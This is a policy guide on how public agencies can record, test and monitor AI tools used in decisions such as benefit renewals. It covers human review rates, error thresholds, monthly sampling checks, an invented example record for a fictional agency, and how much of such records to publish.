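In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) proposes a short record for AI that public bodies use as a source of information. It would cover the intended use, the version tested, the cases left out, the results, the rule for sending outputs to a person, the person responsible for the assessment, and anything untested. Yorke has not tested whether such records help, and leaves the effectiveness of reviewers to a separate assessment. An agency that wants to justify a review level has to include that assessment in its record.

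### From the decision to the signature

The record should start with the decision that the AI affects, how many people that decision affects each year and what they lose if it is wrong. It should then give the level of review the agency chose and the alternatives the agency rejected. For each alternative, it should give the expected number of wrong decisions and the staff time, since readers can't judge the agency's choice without seeing the other options.

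The next part of the record describes the test sample, including who made the reference decisions and which cases the testers left out. Yorke had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight different setups. The default setup matched the human coding on 69.6% of all the questions and on 79.0% of those where all eight setups agreed. The second figure is higher only because it excludes the questions on which the setups disagreed. An agency that leaves disputed cases out of its test could report a similar improvement.

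The agency should also record the dated version of the model. Yorke repeated the default setup five months later using a general model name, which did not fix the version, so Yorke could not separate the effects of the setup from changes over time.

Results by confidence band and group should include counts as well as percentages. The record should also explain where the confidence score comes from. In all eight setups, Yorke flagged any output with a score below 0.99 for review. This rule flagged 36.0% of outputs in the default setup but only 0.9% when the model reasoned step by step first. The second figure may be misleading, because the software could have read the score before the model reached its final answer. But a record that gave only the threshold would have looked the same for both setups.

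The record should state how often reviewers caught the AI's errors and how often they wrongly overturned correct decisions, with the number of cases behind each rate and the reviewers' workload during the test. It should also give the error rate the agency is willing to accept after review, the reason for that figure and the name of the person who set it.

Ali and colleagues recommend setting a numerical limit that the system must meet and a stricter target. A system that meets the limit but misses the target gets conditional approval, with extra checks and a date for reaching the target. They recommend that the business owner, the model's owner and risk staff agree on both figures. In a public agency, a senior official who answers to ministers or legislators should make the final choice, because testing can't show what the figures should be.

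The official who chose the review level should sign the record after the list of known gaps, and should have the power to suspend the system. A caseworker's signature would put the blame on someone who had no say in the procedure.

Finally, the record lists the events that require a new test. These should include changes to the review procedure, such as halving the time for each review, even if the software has not changed.

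### Oregon's statement of responsibility

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) sets out a much simpler approach for state agencies. Agencies specify what staff must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. Before releasing an output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me". Agencies decide whether a review log is appropriate and whether it needs checking. Often an existing approval, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is enough.

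A reviewer's statement can establish who accepted responsibility, which gives an investigator someone to question and may make the reviewer more careful. It can't establish that the output was right, because a reviewer can make the statement sincerely and still be wrong. The caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment, for example, had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was.

Oregon also allows sampling for repetitive work, such as using AI to read scanned documents, but sets no sample size. Suppose a clerk checks 20 of 1,000 scanned forms, and 2% of the forms contain errors. The clerk has a 67% chance of finding no errors, and could then accept responsibility for a batch with 20 incorrect forms. Recording the sample size and the result would at least let a reader see how little the check could show.

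A short form is reasonable for the low-risk uses Oregon intends it for. The State of Oregon's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026) classifies AI that evaluates someone's eligibility for a service as higher-risk and requires approval from the state's chief information officer. The state's *Higher-risk use cases requirements* (2026) adds a testing plan with results and pass marks, a list of changes that trigger new tests, and a public summary of two to three pages. Oregon is still developing these requirements, and the list of tests does not mention reviewers' accuracy.

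Some important systems don't require a form. The State of Oregon's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2026) applies only to generative AI and AI agents, and excludes systems that use only conventional statistics or machine learning, so it might not cover a model that scores benefit claims.

### A required reason for each threshold

Software can also produce much of the record. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAL, a file format NIST developed for security checks. Each check has an entry that states the metric, the threshold and what happens if the system fails. The proposal also requires a justification for the threshold, and has fields for the risk the organisation accepts and any consultation that informed the threshold.

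In one example, a lender compares the rates at which women and men get favourable outcomes. The ratio between the two rates must be at least 0.8, and the justification field cites the "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)". If the system fails, the software can stop the system's training and opens an item for someone to resolve. In a test on 1,000 German credit records, the ratio for age groups was 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50. The researchers corrected only for gender, so the failure on age stayed in the file as an open item.

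An auditor could use such a file to find out which test ran, when, on what data and against which threshold. Staff would also find it harder to lose the record of a failed test or leave a threshold unexplained.

The file can't establish that the explanation is good. For example, American regulators wrote the four-fifths rule for hiring, so a lender would still have to argue that it suits credit. The format also doesn't prevent mistakes in the numbers. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report the gender ratio as 0.818 in one place and 0.787 in another, and only the first would pass the rule.

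The software collects its evidence before launch and measures only the data and the model, so it can't measure how many errors caseworkers catch. An agency would have to measure this itself and enter the result. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues have not tried the format on language models, and they accept that the public needs a separate, readable version. Ugarte founded the company that develops the software.

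An agency can use both approaches, with a named official taking responsibility for a choice and a written reason for each number behind it.

### A one-page record for the fictional agency

The fictional benefits agency's record could look like this. All figures, dates and job titles are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and people affected | Whether to renew a benefit, in 100,000 cases a year. A wrongful refusal stops someone's income. |
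| Review level | Flagged cases. Caseworkers review the middle and low confidence bands, 50,000 renewals a year. The tool decides the high band. |
| Rejected alternatives | Every case: 6,940 wrong decisions a year, for twice the work. Low band only: 9,060. No review: 13,000. |
| Test sample | 4,000 random past renewals, none left out. Qualified staff made the reference decisions without seeing the output. Tool version 2.3. |
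| Accuracy by band | High: 97% (stated confidence 98%). Middle: 85% (90%). Low: 65% (70%). |
| Accuracy by group | In the high band, the tool was wrong in 20 of 200 files with non-English documents and 40 of 1,800 others. |
| Reviewer results | Caseworkers corrected 240 of 400 wrong outputs (60%) and wrongly overturned 20 of 1,000 correct ones (2%), at their normal workload. |
| Expected residual error | 6,870 wrong decisions a year, or 6.9%. Plausible range: 6.0% to 7.7%. |
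| Acceptable residual error | Limit 8%, the error rate before the agency had the tool. Target 6%. The director set both on 11 January. Testing began on 1 February. |
| Known gaps | The agency has not counted wrongful refusals and wrongful awards separately, or tested reviewers in each band. It can't yet route files by language, and will start on 1 June. |
| Decision and signature | Conditional approval from 1 April. Signed by the deputy director for renewals, who can suspend the tool. |
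| Events that require a new test | A new version of the tool, a change in benefit rules, a change in reviewers' workload or screens, a shift of more than five points in the high band's share of cases, a failed monthly check, or 12 months since the last test. |

This record contains the figures critics need to dispute the director's choices, though it doesn't settle those disputes. The director's limit means that the agency must do no worse than it did before, but a claimants' group might reply that 8% was already too high. The group might also object to the launch date, since the director could have waited two months. Between April and June, the agency will release about 830 high-band files with non-English documents, and about 80 of those decisions will be wrong.

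### A monthly check after launch

The record describes the tool as it was in February. To check whether the results still hold, the agency draws 300 cases at random each month from the roughly 4,200 high-band renewals it has released, and qualified staff make reference decisions for them. At the measured error rate of 3%, they should find about nine errors. If they find 16 or more, caseworkers go back to reviewing every high-band case until the agency has found the cause and repeated the test.

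The number 16 is a compromise between false alarms and missed problems. If the true error rate is still 3%, the chance of a false alarm is the sum of the probabilities of finding 16, 17 and so on up to 300 errors:

P(16 or more) = Σ C(300, *k*) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 16 to 300

Here C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 300. The same formula gives the chance of an alarm at other error rates.

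| True error rate | Errors expected in 300 cases | Chance of an alarm in one month |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9 | About 2% |
| 4% | 12 | About 15% |
| 6% | 18 | About 70% |

If the error rate doubles to 6%, the agency has about a 70% chance of noticing in the first month and more than a 90% chance by the end of the second. Each month of delay adds about 125 wrong decisions. A trigger of 14 errors would raise the chance of noticing in the first month to about 86%, but it would also raise the chance of a false alarm to about 7% a month, so the agency would probably have at least one false alarm a year.

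One good month is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, especially if drift is slow. At a 4% error rate, the agency would wait more than six months on average for an alarm, so it should also keep a running total. It checks 3,600 cases a year and would expect about 108 errors at a 3% rate but 144 at 4%, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

An alarm doesn't prove that the tool has drifted. Even if the tool hasn't changed, the agency has about a one-in-five chance of at least one false alarm a year. The original test may also have understated the error rate by chance. If the high band's true error rate had been 3.8% from the start, which is consistent with the test results, the chance of an alarm would be about 11% each month.

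A false alarm mainly wastes staff time. If reviewers catch 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly overturn 2% of its correct decisions, reviewing the high band prevents more errors than it adds once the tool's error rate passes about 3.2%. At a 3% error rate, a month of unnecessary review would take up to 4,200 reviews and add about six wrong decisions on balance. At 6%, a month of review would prevent about 70 on balance.

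The trigger has to change in June, when the agency starts sending files with non-English documents to caseworkers. The error rate among the remaining high-band cases should then be about 2.2%, or about seven errors in 300 cases. A trigger of 13 errors would keep the chance of a false alarm at about 2%, whereas the old trigger would miss more real problems.

The monthly check covers only cases that caseworkers don't see, so it can't show whether caseworkers have become less careful. The agency has to repeat its reviewer test to find that out. It can also track how many renewals fall into each band, which needs no reference decisions and may reveal a change in the caseload within days.

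American states already do checks of this kind for SNAP. Besides auditing households that receive it, they review a monthly sample of households they refused, cut off or suspended, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) requires each state to document its sampling procedures in full and submit its sampling plan for federal approval. A state reviews about 1,000 cases a year, according to *What to Know About the SNAP PER* (2026), a guide from APHSA, an association of state human services agencies. The fictional agency's 3,600 checks a year are a heavier burden. At half an hour each, they would take 150 hours a month, or roughly one full-time post.

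### Pass marks, failed tests and raw data

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to test them against pass marks set in advance, or "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*). An agency can apply the same rule to its reviewers by sending their pass mark to its auditor before testing starts.

Setting the limit early can expose mistakes in the plan. When a bank tried Ali and colleagues' method, staff found that they had set one target looser than the limit it was supposed to improve on, and that one design relied on the model to evaluate its own output.

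The record should list every test, including those the system failed. Suppose an office will release a group of decisions only if a sample of 300 contains nine errors or fewer, and the true error rate is 4%. The system has about a 24% chance of passing a single test. If the office runs five tests and reports only the best, the chance that it can report a pass is about 74%. A reader who sees all five results, only one of them a pass, will understand that the passing result was luck.

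Staff may also be tempted to explain away individual errors. The US Department of Agriculture's inspector general (USDA OIG) found that states had weakened their SNAP reviews by using consultants and error review committees to mitigate errors. The fictional agency's managers would feel similar pressure in a month with 16 errors, since removing one would avoid thousands of reviews. The staff who make the reference decisions should therefore not know the running count, and any later correction should leave the original entry visible.

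The agency needs to keep the raw outputs as well as the summary. Yorke tested 17 setups but could analyse only eight because someone deleted the cloud environment that stored the rest of the data. The agency could lose the evidence for its review level in the same way when it changes vendors.

### Publishing a summary without helping fraudsters

Agencies often object that publishing such a record would help people cheat. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) distinguishes between giving regulators access to a system and showing its criteria to the people it assesses, who may then adapt their behaviour to the rules. An agency can therefore give its auditor the full record and publish a shorter version.

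The risk of cheating is also easy to exaggerate. In a draft of *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure makes gaming likely only in limited situations.

The fictional agency could safely publish nearly everything on its one page. An applicant who learns that the tool decides half of all renewals still doesn't know how to get into that half. The agency should withhold details that would help applicants do so, such as which documents raise the tool's confidence. It can describe the monthly check openly, because every released high-band case has the same roughly 7% chance of selection, whatever the applicant does.

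If caseworkers miss 40% of errors, honest applicants need to know that to judge whether the promised review protects them. Publishing the figure might encourage some dishonest applicants, but they couldn't learn from it which errors caseworkers miss. An agency that says it withholds its catch rate to prevent fraud may be trying to avoid embarrassment.

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) tells departments to imagine that someone has requested the full record under freedom of information law, and to publish whatever they would have to release. Where a detail is sensitive, they can describe it more broadly or mark the field as exempt and give a reason. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) also recommends completing a record even when the agency can publish none of it, because the work makes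 staff think through the risks.

### A lighter version for small agencies

British teams usually need three to five hours to complete a transparency record once they have the information, according to the UK government. The tests take much longer, and a town hall with two clerks can't make 4,000 reference decisions.

Even a small agency should base the amount of testing it does on the stakes. Ali and colleagues score a system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of a mistake from 1 to 4, then average the two and round up. At the lowest level, people grade at least 100 items. A town that uses software to renew parking permits could do the same and write half a page covering the decision, the review level, the number of errors found, the main gap, the responsible official's name and the date of the next test. If staff found no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as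 high as about 3%, which may be acceptable for parking permits.

A small agency that decides disability benefits needs a larger test than this, but it can share the work with others. If ten councils use the same tool and have similar rules and caseloads, each could contribute 100 reference decisions, and together they could test the software on 1,000 cases. Each council would still have to test its own reviewers, since the clerks in one office may be more careful than those in another.

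An agency that can't afford even a shared test can have staff decide cases without the AI. If it instead uses the AI and has staff review every case, it should record that it has not measured how many errors the reviewers catch, and it should not tell the public that review makes the decisions accurate.
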